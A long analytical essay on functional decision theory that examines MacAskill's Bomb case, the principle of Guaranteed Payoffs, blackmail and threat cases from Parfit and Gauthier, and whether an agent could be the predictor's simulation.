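Philosophers were arguing about refusals of this kind decades before FDT. Schwarz complained in his referee report that Yudkowsky and Soares had overlooked this work, in particular David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, which contains a theory closely resembling theirs.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes threats from warnings. Saying that I will do something unless you comply is a threat if doing it would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse only for you. Stormy makes a threat. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner keeps up the mortgage is giving a warning, and will repossess the house even if the owner ignores the warning. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, while a threat-ignorer never gives in to them, even when she knows that refusing will be worse for her.

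Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work for him by repeatedly threatening to blow up the island. The slave escapes by turning herself into a threat-ignorer, since he can see that threatening her would now be pointless. By bad luck, he then briefly forgets that she has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. She ignores the threat, as she is now disposed to do, and they die.

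Parfit thinks it was rational for her to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it, and he calls her "rationally irrational". He also remarks that the threat-fulfiller foolishly failed to threaten to ignore any change in her dispositions. If the threat-fulfiller had done so, she could not have freed herself, and the two would have been in a commitment race.

Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it, and at first he accepted that the islander should keep her coconut. FDT resembles this view, but it would probably tell her to hand the coconut over. She knows the threat came from a lapse of memory, and the man threatening her would have made the same slip whatever her procedure returned for that input. She can refuse his calculated threats and give in to his absent-minded ones, so long as he can't fake absent-mindedness. Gauthier thought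 she might reasonably have expected any such exception to weaken the disposition. FDT judges each output separately, which saves her life here but doesn't help Schwarz's agent, who can't tell a mistaken threat from any other.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit discusses several revisions Gauthier made to his view. Under one of them, an agent should act on a disposition only if she still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. The islander no longer has reason to believe this, so she may give up the coconut. Parfit then changes the story so that ignoring an earlier threat had saved her life. The disposition has now been worth having overall, so under the revised view she should die rather than give up the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

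In the cases from the debate about FDT, Gauthier's revision gives a combination of answers that many people would like. Parfit's hitchhiker pays the driver because being someone who pays got her out of the desert. Schwarz's agent also pays her blackmailer, because being someone who refuses has failed to protect her and, since she will face such a threat only once, has brought her no earlier benefit. But a blackmailer can predict that she will stop refusing as soon as he threatens her, so her disposition will deter him no better than a CDT agent's would.

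Gauthier developed his theory partly with nuclear deterrence in mind, where the agent is the one making the threat. In 1984 he argued that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it was rational to retaliate after deterrence had failed, since the value of the policy had depended on being willing to do so. Parfit replied, "So what?" He could see why the agent's prospects had once depended on that willingness, but not why she should stick to it now. David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* also denies that a rational intention makes the act rational, and insists on judging the two separately. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) departs from parts of his earlier paper. According to MacIntosh (2022), the 1984 theory is supposed to count both keeping assurances and carrying out deterrent threats as rational, while the 1994 theory is supposed to count only keeping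 assurances.

Parfit's case against Gauthier depends on separating a disposition from the acts it produces. The disposition is useful because it keeps threats away, and the acts are its "unwelcome side-effects". If a drug could make someone immune to a robber's threats by driving him temporarily mad, it might be rational to take it, but whatever he did while mad would still be mad. A defender of FDT will deny that refusing a blackmailer is a mere side effect. An accurate blackmailer leaves the agent alone because he has worked out how her decision procedure responds to threats, and that procedure can't return "refuse" when he predicts it and "pay" when she uses it. This is a good reply when the blackmailer has predicted correctly, but then he makes no threat and she has nothing to refuse. When he has predicted wrongly, she is in the islander's position, except that she doesn't know he made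 a mistake until she has decided to refuse.

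## The Bomb case and the principle of guaranteed payoffs

An agent who would refuse a blackmailer hopes he will predict this and leave her alone, but she suffers if he predicts wrongly. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case in which a similar mistake harms an agent who follows FDT. Her life is at stake, and she could have saved at most $100.

In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to find out which box she would take. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted she would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. His predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. He wrote in a note that he had predicted Right and therefore put the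 bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life and is the last person in the universe. She knows that she will never meet anyone again or face another predicted choice, so her choice can't protect her reputation or deter anybody.

MacAskill argues that under FDT the agent in Bomb should take Left, and that this violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. Under that principle, an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's payoff should take the act with the highest payoff. He thinks such a choice doesn't require a theory of expected utility, and that any plausible decision theory should satisfy the principle.

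### How FDT arrives at Left

Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad for the agent to lose as burning to death. If her procedure returns "Right", the predictor almost certainly foresaw it, and she pays $100. If it returns "Left", he almost certainly foresaw that instead, so there is no bomb and she pays nothing. There is a probability of 10⁻²⁴ that he was wrong and she burns. Her expected losses are:

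- **Right:** $100
- **Left:** 10⁻²⁴ × D

FDT therefore recommends Left if D is less than $10²⁶, which is nearly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. In the comments on Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), Heighn suggests valuing the agent's life at $1,000,000, which gives Left an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁸. Heighn concedes that FDT would recommend Right to someone who valued her life infinitely. But such a person could hardly use expected utility, since almost everything she does carries some risk of death.

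Left has the lower expected cost even if the predictor is much less accurate than this. If D is $10 million, he can err up to about once in 100,000 times. The calculation is the same as for blackmail, with $100 as the demand and D as the loss from exposure.

CDT and EDT agents take Right for the same reasons that they take both transparent boxes. The bomb is already in Left, and since they can see it, taking Left would not be evidence that the box is empty.

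### What the predictor's model saw

MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw, and FDT's recommendation depends on it. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box and no note, the predictor learned only how the real agent responds to an empty box. Her response to a bomb is a separate output of her decision procedure, and nothing the predictor did depended on it. FDT therefore recommends taking Right, and the case is no longer a counterexample.

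For FDT to recommend Left, the predictor must have worked out what she would do on seeing the bomb and the note. But then the note can influence the very choice it reports. Suppose he always leaves a note and wants it to be true. What he can write depends on how she would respond to each note:

| If the note says "Right" and Left holds a bomb, she takes | If the note says "Left" and Left is empty, she takes | Notes that would be true |
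|---|---|---|
| Right | Left | Either |
| Left | Left | Only "Left" |
| Right | Right | Only "Right" |
| Left | Right | Neither |

The agent in the bottom row always does the opposite of what the note predicts, so no honest predictor can write her an accurate one. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) worked out that if the error rate of one in a trillion trillion holds for every possible agent, including this one, the predictor can leave truthful notes no more than once in a trillion trillion times. Assuming that notes are this rare whatever the prediction, the commenter found that FDT recommends Left when there is no note and Right when a note reports a bomb.

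MacAskill could reply that the predictor only has to be accurate about this particular agent, who isn't contrary. But the top row, where she takes Right if she sees a bomb and Left if she sees an empty box, is still a problem. Her choice would make either note correct, so the predictor has to choose which one to leave. If he always chooses "Left", she almost never sees a bomb, and FDT has no objection to her paying $100 if she does. Soares, in a comment on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, says that the predictor would have to be "trigger-happy" to force him to take Left, but a very slight tendency to plant the bomb would be enough. On Heighn's calculation, which values a life at $1,000,000, Left is better if the chance that the predictor plants the bomb exceeds 10⁻²⁰.

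Removing the note doesn't solve these problems, because the boxes are open and the bomb itself reveals the prediction. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's post, proposes that every decision problem should include a well-specified way of putting agents into it. MacAskill's version of Bomb doesn't meet this standard.

### Bomb*

In July 2026, a blogger sympathetic to FDT rewrote the case to fill these gaps and called the new version Bomb*. Both boxes are transparent, there is no note, and the agent sees a bomb in Left. A commenter named Said Achmiz had wondered what $100 could mean to the last person in existence. In Bomb*, taking Right instead sets off a glitter bomb that takes the agent hours to clean out of her living room. The predictor considered what she would do if she saw a bomb in Left. He put a bomb there if he predicted that she would take Right, and nothing if he predicted that she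 would take Left. His failure rate in this situation is again one in a trillion trillion.

Because the predictor considers only her response to a bomb, he never has to choose between two predictions that would both come true. Nor can she prove him wrong by taking Right when she finds Left empty, since he predicted only what she would do if she found a bomb there. The rewrite also omits the simulation, which some defenders of FDT use to argue that the agent can't be sure she is the real person.

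FDT clearly recommends Left in Bomb*, unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as a few hours of cleaning. MacAskill's objection therefore still applies to the repaired case. The blogger who wrote Bomb* accepts that FDT recommends Left and defends the recommendation, but admits that it is still counterintuitive.

The rewrite doesn't make the agent's confidence in the predictor any more realistic. Suppose that before she saw the boxes, she would have assigned probability p to someone planting a bomb regardless of what she would do. Taking Left then has an expected cost of at least p × D. With the original $100 fee and a D of $10 million, FDT recommends Right once p is above about one in 100,000. Anyone who woke up next to a bomb and heard a story about an almost perfect predictor should have at least that much doubt, and several commenters said they would take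 Right for this reason. FDT would probably advise a real person to pay, as with the $1 blackmail demand. A critic can stipulate an agent without such doubts, but readers may find it hard to imagine being her.

### An agent who should almost never be there

Heighn's main reply in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* is that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. The post quotes Vaniver, another commenter on MacAskill's critique, who compared condemning the agent who burns to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. Vaniver wrote that they should be judged by what they knew when they boarded. Demski similarly compares the agent to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. Both judge her choice by the probabilities that held before she saw the bomb.

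These comparisons leave out that the agent in Bomb has yet to choose. She can still avoid the fire by paying $100, whereas the passengers can't get off the plane once it starts to fall and the gambler can't withdraw the bet. Achmiz made this point repeatedly in reply to Heighn, though he agreed that taking Left would be a fine gamble if the agent had to commit before looking into the boxes.

Soares has a different reply, which is to split the problem in two. If the predictor has malfunctioned, the agent should take Right. If he is accurate, an agent who takes Left on seeing a bomb never sees one, so the description of the problem is false. Soares then weighs the two possibilities by their probabilities and takes Left. He compares this to choosing "low", "middle" or "high" without knowing which of three equally likely games one is playing:

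| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowball | $5 | $4 | $0 |
| Highball | $0 | $4 | $5 |
| Extremeball | $5 | $4 | $5 |
| Average | $3.33 | $4 | $3.33 |

"Middle" is the best choice, although it isn't the best in any single game. Soares thinks it would be unfair to tell a player afterwards that "middle" was foolish because the game turned out to be extremeball.

Achmiz replied that the agent in Bomb does know which game she is playing. This seems right if she is going to take Left, since the bomb in front of her then shows that the predictor was wrong. Soares says he shares the intuition that she should save herself. He thinks the competing intuition is stronger when one weighs them fairly, but he doesn't explain in this discussion how he weighed them.

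### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and leaving the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent and full, though many people approve of both acts. If the driver is 99% accurate and being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, hitchhikers who would pay lose an average of $10,990, compared with $990,000 for those who would not.

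Several commenters on MacAskill's post concluded that the principle must be wrong. MacAskill can accept these results, because he evaluates acts and characters separately. The right act in the city is to keep the money, even though the right sort of person to be is someone who pays. People who think that paying is itself the right act can't accept the principle, but they don't have to take the bomb either. The three cases differ in other ways:

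| | What the agent knows | What following FDT costs her | What she gains if the predictor expects her to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | She is safe | $1,000 | Rescue, worth $1,000,000 |
| Transparent boxes | Box B is full | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Bomb | Left contains a bomb | Her life | $100 |

The hitchhiker is rescued because the driver correctly predicts that she will pay, and the agent who finds a million dollars in box B gets it because the predictor correctly predicted that he would take only that box. But an agent who sees the bomb and takes Left has gained nothing from being someone who takes Left, because the predictor wrongly predicted that she would take Right.

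Achmiz said that he would pay the driver and take Right. Heighn thought this inconsistent, because paying the driver and taking Left are both sacrifices that can no longer affect whether the predictor treated the agent well. Achmiz answered that the driver has saved his life and wants far less in return, while taking Left would kill him and gain him nothing. Gauthier's revised view, under which an agent acts on a disposition only if having it has made her life go better, would support the same pair of choices. It would leave an agent open to large blackmail demands, but in Bomb she loses only $100, because the predictor foresees that she would take Right on seeing a bomb.

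Another reader of Heighn's post suggested a case in which the agent has already benefited but would have to give up her life to keep her commitment. A lender offers her $1,000 now for $1,100 in a year. He lends only to people who would repay him even if, by very bad luck, they needed the money to stay alive, and he has experts who can reliably tell what she would do. The reader thought that being such a person could benefit her. Achmiz disagreed, although he would accept a device that killed her if she failed to repay. The borrower, like the hitchhiker, has received what she wanted, but many people will still think that she should keep the money and live. So people's judgements seem to depend on the size of the sacrifice as well as on whether the agent has already benefited.

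### Whether the principle begs the question

One commenter complained that Guaranteed Payoffs does little more than judge FDT by the standards of CDT. This is a little unfair, because EDT also satisfies the principle, even though it disagrees with CDT about Newcomb's problem. MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog think that the principle follows from what it means to choose under certainty. If an agent knows exactly what each box will bring her, she only has to pick the better result. Some defenders of FDT told Bentham's Bulldog that it was unfair to say that an agent who takes Left burns "for no benefit", since she benefits from having a procedure that returns "Left". He replied that by the time she chooses, she knows that taking Left will bring her no benefit.

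Demski's comments help to show where the two sides disagree. Suppose someone finds a bomb in one box and a $100 fee on the other, and nobody has predicted anything. FDT, CDT and EDT all recommend paying the fee. Bomb is the same problem for CDT and EDT, because the boxes contain the same things, but a very different one for FDT, because the bomb is there as a result of a prediction about her. Guaranteed Payoffs implies that this history can't matter once she knows what is in the boxes, which FDT denies.

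Ordinary examples can't settle the disagreement. Everyone agrees that a person should take a $100 bill over a $1 bill, but that judgement fits a narrower principle equally well: an agent who is certain of the payoffs should take the largest, provided that nobody has acted on a prediction of her choice. FDT satisfies this narrower principle. To show that the broader principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, is true, a critic needs cases with predictors, and intuitions about those cases conflict, since Bomb supports the principle and Parfit's hitchhiker counts against it. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore adds less to the intuition about Bomb than it first appears to.

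Vaniver offers another case against the principle, without life-or-death stakes. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin that pays her $2 if she wins and costs her $1 if she loses. He will honour her winnings only if he predicts that she would have paid if she had lost. The bet is worth 50 cents to someone who would pay and nothing to someone who wouldn't. When the agent loses, she is certain that paying will cost her $1, so according to Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep it. Like the agent in Bomb, she would be giving something up after learning that things had gone badly for her. Many people would pay, though perhaps only because they had agreed to the bet.

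### Near-certainty

MacAskill anticipates the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. He replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that one could in any case state a similar principle for agents who are almost certain.

The second reply works well for CDT. If D is $10 million, a CDT agent pays the $100 as long as she thinks there is more than one chance in 100,000 that the bomb is real. The reply works less well for EDT. Suppose an EDT agent trusts what she knows about the predictor in Bomb*, but thinks there is one chance in a billion that an empty box would look to her as if it contained a bomb. If she sees a bomb and takes Left, then either the predictor has made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake or she is having a one-in-a-billion hallucination. The hallucination is a million billion times more likely,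 so taking Left would be excellent evidence that the box is empty, and EDT recommends it.

An EDT agent who also had ordinary doubts about the predictor would probably go back to taking Right. But if she trusts the predictor completely and is almost certain of what she sees, she takes Left, as the FDT agent does. MacAskill's claim that EDT gets Bomb right thus depends on her being certain of what she sees. If she is only nearly certain, the case could become an argument for CDT against both EDT and FDT.

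### Tiny chances of horrible deaths

Another commenter on MacAskill's post objected that Bomb exploits a bias. Suppose that pressing a button wins $100 but carries a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death. The commenter thought that most people wouldn't press it. Yet they take far larger risks whenever they cross a road, and all three decision theories recommend pressing the button if burning to death is less bad than losing $10²⁶. People's horror at burning to death may therefore make FDT look worse than it is.

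This could explain why someone would hesitate to adopt a policy of taking Left. It doesn't explain the reaction to an agent who is looking at the bomb, because she is certain to burn if she takes Left, rather than facing a tiny chance of it.

The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, an agent who would take Left loses $10 on average, and one who would take Right loses about $100. FDT still recommends Left to an agent who can see the fine, and she loses $900 more than she had to. That looks like a mistake to anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs, but it no longer looks insane, and some people will think the lower average loss makes up for it. Much of the original case's force does seem to come from the horror of the bomb.

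### Bomb as a ransom demand

A defence of FDT published in July 2026 compares Bomb to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it loses the data, but the extortionist has wasted his effort and attracted the police. He therefore predicts the company's response before deciding whether to attack. In MacAskill's wording, the predictor puts a bomb in Left and leaves a note if it predicts Right, which corresponds to expecting the company to pay. It leaves no bomb if it predicts Left, which corresponds to expecting a refusal. The comparison adds only the extortionist's own losses, which give him a reason not to attack companies that would refuse.

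The comparison makes taking Left easier to understand. A company known to refuse ransoms will suffer fewer attacks, and its directors might accept an occasional disaster to keep that reputation. But much of the appeal of refusing comes from the fact that a real company has to deter future extortionists and that its refusal hurts the present one. MacAskill deliberately removed both features from Bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, so she will never face another threat, and the predictor who planted the bomb is dead.

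Under FDT, a real company would probably pay such a small ransom anyway, since few criminals predict their victims well enough to make refusing worthwhile. If a criminal did predict that well, a company that refused after a mistaken attack would be in the same position as the agent in Bomb, and a critic would say it too should pay the $100.

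## Could the person choosing be the simulation?

MacAskill's predictor simulated the agent before deciding whether to put a bomb in Left. If the predictor wanted to know how she would respond to a bomb, the simulated agent must have seen one in Left too. Some defenders of FDT infer that an agent who sees the bomb can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, nobody is in danger yet, and taking Left will cause the predictor to leave the real box empty.

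If these defenders are right, the agent isn't certain what taking Left would cause, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to her. She would also have an ordinary causal reason to take Left, with no need for counterpossible supposition.

### Predicting someone by copying her

The idea is older than FDT: Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls it the only justification for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem that makes sense to him. A person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an odd number of letters. Aaronson therefore concludes that a reliable predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of her.

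Neal thinks that a predictor could do moderately well from statistics about different categories of people, but that near-perfect prediction requires simulating a person's thoughts. On a functionalist view, a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious and couldn't tell that it wasn't the real person. Neal argues that CDT then recommends one-boxing. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the arithmetic. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If she is the real person, it costs her $1,000. When she thinks the two equally likely, one-boxing is better on average by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000, or $499,500.

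This involves no backward causation, because the model chooses before the predictor fills the box. In the comments on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, Neal compares the agent to someone who knows she is descended from a famous person but not whether she is a grandchild or great-grandchild. An agent can use CDT despite that kind of uncertainty.

### dxu's argument and Schwarz's answer

In 2019 the LessWrong user dxu used a similar idea against Schwarz. Suppose a predictor forecasts the result of a chess game between you and Kasparov, and gives you $500 if it predicts that you would win. The game never takes place. One could tell the same story from the point of view of the hypothetical player, who suddenly finds himself sitting opposite Kasparov and doesn't know he is hypothetical.

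According to dxu, every thought experiment in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper could be told this way. Someone who receives a blackmailer's threat may be the real target or only a hypothetical target the blackmailer is imagining. If he pays, he is almost certainly real. If he refuses, he is very probably hypothetical, and his refusal makes a threat against the real target unlikely. On dxu's view, he should choose according to which of the two he would rather be.

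When a reader showed him this argument in 2020, Schwarz answered, "I am sure that I am the real version of myself." He was also sure that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

dxu's argument doesn't require the predictor to create a conscious simulation. If he made his forecast some other way, dxu conceded, the hypothetical player would have no point of view, though one could still write from it, as novelists do. Schwarz's answer seems decisive against this version, because a person who doesn't exist can't wonder whether he is real. It is weaker if the blackmailer runs a faithful simulation. A simulated Schwarz would be just as sure that he was the real one, and he would be wrong. But Schwarz's story mentions no simulation, and another LessWrong user pointed out that a blackmailer might simply notice that his target looks nervous.

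According to dxu, the agent's choice determines whether she is the real person or the simulation. A CDT agent can't reason this way. She has to estimate how likely she is to be the simulation, and then ask what each choice would cause. In Bomb, that probability depends on what she expects to choose.

### Two self-supporting answers in Bomb

The following calculation is this report's own. It assumes that the predictor runs one simulation, that the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left, and that she cares about the real person as much as about herself. A real person who finds Left empty takes it and loses nothing. The calculation also assumes that burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million and that the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times.

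Suppose the agent expects to take Left. The model always sees a bomb, but the real person would almost never see one, because the model would have taken Left. The agent sees a bomb, so she should be almost sure that she is the model. Left then looks far better than Right. If she takes Left, the real box will almost certainly be empty, but if she takes Right, the predictor will put a bomb in front of a real person who she expects will take Left and burn.

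Now suppose the agent expects to take Right. The model would then have taken Right too, so the real person also sees a bomb, and the agent should think she is equally likely to be the model or the real person. Taking Left saves the real person $100 if the agent is the model, but kills the agent if she is the real person, so Right looks far better.

| What she expects to do | Probability that she is the model | Expected loss if she takes Left | Expected loss if she takes Right |
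|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Almost 1 | Almost $0 | About $10,000,000 |
| Take Right | About ½ | About $5,000,000 | About $100 |

Either choice therefore looks best to an agent who already expects to make it. Cooper and colleagues call such a policy ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policy with the highest expected value in advance is ratifiable, but note that others may be too.

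Their results also provide a way to check the table. In problems like this one, a policy is ratifiable if its expected value, calculated in advance, doesn't slope upwards from it towards either act. Let D be the $10 million, and suppose that the model and the real person each take Left with probability q, using independent coin tosses. Ignoring the predictor's errors, the expected loss is:

(1 − q) × (q × D + (1 − q) × $100)

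The first factor is the probability that the model takes Right, so that the predictor plants a bomb. The second is what the real person then loses. The expected loss is $100 when q is 0 and nothing when q is 1, but it rises to about $2.5 million in between. Someone who is sure to take Right would therefore do worse by becoming slightly more likely to take Left, although she would do best by switching to Left completely. The midpoint, where the slope is zero, is also ratifiable, even though it is the worst policy. A prisoner's dilemma between twins, one of the examples Cooper and colleagues work through, also has a ratifiable policy that is the worst possible.

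UDT picks Left because it compares whole policies, and a policy sets both the model's choice and the real person's. Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves that, in general, being self-supporting in this sense is necessary but not sufficient for UDT to pick a policy. An EDT agent who is unsure whether she is the model also takes Left, because her choice is evidence of what the other version does.

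A CDT agent's choice depends on how likely she initially thinks she is to take Left. If she puts the probability below about 50%, Right looks better, which makes her still less likely to take Left. Most people who imagine looking at a live bomb presumably start below 50%, so telling them that they might be the simulation gives them no reason to change their minds.

Running more simulations doesn't help, because each model's lower chance of affecting the real person cancels out the agent's higher chance of being a model. Suppose the predictor runs a thousand simulations and bases his prediction on one picked at random. An agent who expects to take Right should now be 99.9% sure that she is a model, but any one model has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of affecting the real person.

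The reply works better with transparent boxes, if the model sees two full ones. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that seeing the million may make an agent who is inclined to one-box more confident that she is real, which makes two-boxing more attractive. But she should still think it about 50% likely that she is the model, which is enough to favour one-boxing. An agent who expects to two-box should be almost sure that she is the model, because a real two-boxer would almost never see a full box B. That gives her a strong reason to one-box, so one-boxing is the only choice she still has reason to make once she expects to make it.

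In the blackmail case, the answer depends on the size of the demand. By the same method, paying supports itself only if exposure would cost more than twice what the blackmailer asks. If exposure costs $100,000, refusing has an expected cost of $50,000. A target who expects to pay $1 therefore has no reason to reconsider, but one who expects to pay $99,000 does. At the higher demand, refusing is the only choice that supports itself.

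### Whether the model cares about the real person

All this assumes that the model cares what happens to someone else. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Wei Dai considers an agent who cares only about herself, whether she is the model or the real person. If she is the model, her choice makes no difference to her, because the simulation ends as soon as she has chosen. If she is real, taking Left will burn her, so she takes Right. Even if she had expected to take Left and is almost sure that she is the model, that expectation no longer gives her a reason to take Left, because her choice affects her only if she is real.

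Dai points out that UDT can't represent these preferences. Its utility function gives a number to each possible history of the world. A history includes everything that happens to the model and to the real person, but it doesn't mark which of them is "me". The selfish agent would rate the same history differently depending on which of them she was. UDT in effect makes her altruistic towards her copies.

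Dai thinks this is a problem if the theory is for humans, who plausibly have some such selfish values. It matters less for designed AI systems, because Dai doesn't think it makes sense to give them such values. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to commit, before opening her eyes, to taking Left. Dai agreed, but replied that the person could still say she had made no such commitment and that taking Right was now rational for her. Dai didn't know how to answer her without showing that something was wrong with her values.

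Bentham's Bulldog uses the same point against the simulation reply. Decision theorists generally assume that agents are self-interested, and a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real person. Proponents of the simulation argument had noticed this gap. Neal's 2006 paper, *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, explicitly assumes that the simulated person has sympathy for the real one, or that both had always meant to give the money to charity. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail at this assumption.

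A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's essay replied that he wasn't selfish in this way, and that if he were in a simulation he would want the version of himself outside it to be happy too. He accepted that FDT works badly for people who are selfish in this way, but thought every other decision theory does too. Suppose someone is about to be copied, and one copy will choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two for the other copy. Beforehand, he doesn't know which copy he will be, so he wants the chooser to give the two scoops away. Once he knows he is the chooser, he wants the single scoop. This shows that such selfishness leads people to regret their earlier plans, but not that it is irrational.

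Complete selfishness is a strong assumption, however. Left looks best to an agent who expects to take it if she gives the real person at least slightly more than a trillion-trillionth of the weight she gives herself. Many people would surely care that much about someone with their memories and plans. But an agent who expects to take Right would have to care about the real person roughly 100,000 times as much as about herself before Left looked better. So sympathy for the real person keeps Left self-supporting, but it doesn't give anyone who expects to take Right a reason to switch.

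### Whether the model is conscious

Bentham's Bulldog also objects that he knows he isn't the model, because he is conscious and one can stipulate that the model isn't. The LessWrong reader who denied being selfish found this stipulation odd. If the agent can tell that she is conscious and the model is not, that difference affects her reasoning, and the model will predict her badly.

This reply works if functionalism is true. If it isn't, an unconscious model might go through the same steps as the agent, including "I am conscious, so I am not the model", and then take Right as she does. It would predict her perfectly, and she would still be correct to conclude that she was real. So a defender who uses the simulation reply has to assume a controversial theory of consciousness, and also that the model cares about the real person.

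FDT needs neither assumption. It recommends Left because the predictor's model runs the agent's decision procedure, whether or not the model feels anything. The simulation reply was meant to make this recommendation easier to accept by giving the agent an ordinary reason to follow it, but an agent who knows she is real doesn't have that reason. A critic can also leave the simulation out, as in Bomb*.

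### A father is not a simulation

In Procreation, the father may have used the same decision procedure as his son, but he was living his own life and not trying to predict anyone. The son has no reason to wonder whether he is really his father, or a model whose choice will determine whether the real son is born.

He might not know which generation of his family he belongs to, as in the three-generation version of the case, but this wouldn't give him a causal reason to have a child. Whether he is the founder or the founder's grandson, he has already been born, and his life will be worth 100 if he stays childless and 60 if he has a child.

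## Judging single acts or whole policies

An agent who is sure that she is real, and who can see the bomb in Left, knows what will happen if she takes either box. FDT still recommends Left, while its critics say she should take the other box and pay the $100. The two sides can agree on every fact in the case. The critics judge her act by what she knows when she chooses, whereas FDT's defenders judge the policy behind it by how well they would have expected that policy to do before anyone looked in the box. They disagree about the blackmail cases for the same reason.

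### Rating a policy by the prior

In the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski defends judging whole policies. Demski wants every problem to specify its "construction", the process that puts agents into it. MacAskill begins Bomb with the bomb already in place, but he also mentions a predictor and an error rate, which implies that things could have gone differently. The construction gives a probability to each way things could have gone. These probabilities form the prior, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility under that prior.

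This is UDT's standard. Demski thinks FDT does better than its rivals only to the extent that it meets this standard, and concedes that the 2017 paper should have spelled out its claim for some simple class of problems. In Bomb, at least, applying the standard doesn't require supposing anything impossible, only knowing how often people with each policy burn and how often they pay.

### A blackmail in two stages

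Demski suggests thinking of such problems as games with a single player. Suppose a blackmailer demands $10,000 for keeping a secret, and exposure would cost his target $100,000. He works out how she would answer a threat, and he is right 99% of the time. He threatens her if and only if he predicts that she would pay. As a game tree, the problem has two stages:

```
Stage 1: her procedure runs in the blackmailer's model of her
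|
|-- "Pay" ------- 99%: he threatens her --> Stage 2
|                  1%: he leaves her alone ($0)
|
|-- "Refuse" ----  1%: he threatens her --> Stage 2
                  99%: he leaves her alone ($0)

Stage 2: he has threatened her, and her procedure runs in her own head
|
|-- "Pay" ------- she loses $10,000
|-- "Refuse" ---- she loses $100,000
```

If her procedure could give different answers at the two stages, she would have four possible strategies, with these expected losses:

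| | She pays at stage 2 | She refuses at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model pays at stage 1 | $9,900 | $99,000 |
| Model refuses at stage 1 | $100 | $1,000 |

Paying is better in both rows, because by stage 2 the threat has arrived and $10,000 is less than $100,000. This is the critics' whole argument. But her procedure receives the same input at both stages, so it returns the same answer, and only two of the four cells are open to her. Paying throughout loses $9,900, and refusing throughout loses $1,000. The best overall strategy is therefore to refuse, even though refusing at the last node costs her $90,000 more than paying.

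Demski describes UDT, in games like this, as choosing the best strategy without also requiring it to be the best from every later point (subgame-optimality). CDT in effect imposes this requirement.

The target of blackmail loses least when the predictor expects her to refuse but she pays. Yudkowsky once imagined a two-boxer named Rachel who envies only the choice made by Irene, a one-boxer. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* disputes this, arguing that Rachel would rather have Irene's disposition while the predictor is looking and then take both boxes. The target of blackmail would likewise prefer to be someone who refuses until a threat arrives by mistake, and then to pay. An accurate predictor makes this almost impossible to plan. The critics think that she should still pay if she somehow finds herself able to, and under Demski's standard the only reason to refuse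 at that point is that refusing belongs to the better policy.

Vaniver's comparison with a passenger whose plane crashes has no such final decision node, because the passenger's only choice is whether to board. A closer comparison would be an airline that takes $100 off the fare for passengers it predicts would never use the parachute under their seat. Someone might sensibly want to be such a passenger, but it is much less obvious that she should leave the parachute there when the engines fail, even though she has benefited from the discount.

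### The sandwich objection

Demski had already proposed the prior as a standard in comments on a draft of MacAskill's critique, and MacAskill replied with an example about choosing a sandwich. Suppose someone's prior was that they prefer avocado to hummus, but they have since tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility according to the prior, yet they should obviously eat the hummus.

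Demski replied that a policy can depend on tastes. Suppose I initially think it 70% likely that I will prefer avocado to hummus. Eating the sandwich I prefer is worth 1, and eating the other is worth 0. Under that prior, the expected value is 0.7 for always choosing avocado, 0.3 for always choosing hummus, and 1 for choosing whichever I turn out to prefer. The best policy under the prior therefore has me eat hummus if I discover that I prefer it, so MacAskill's objection fails.

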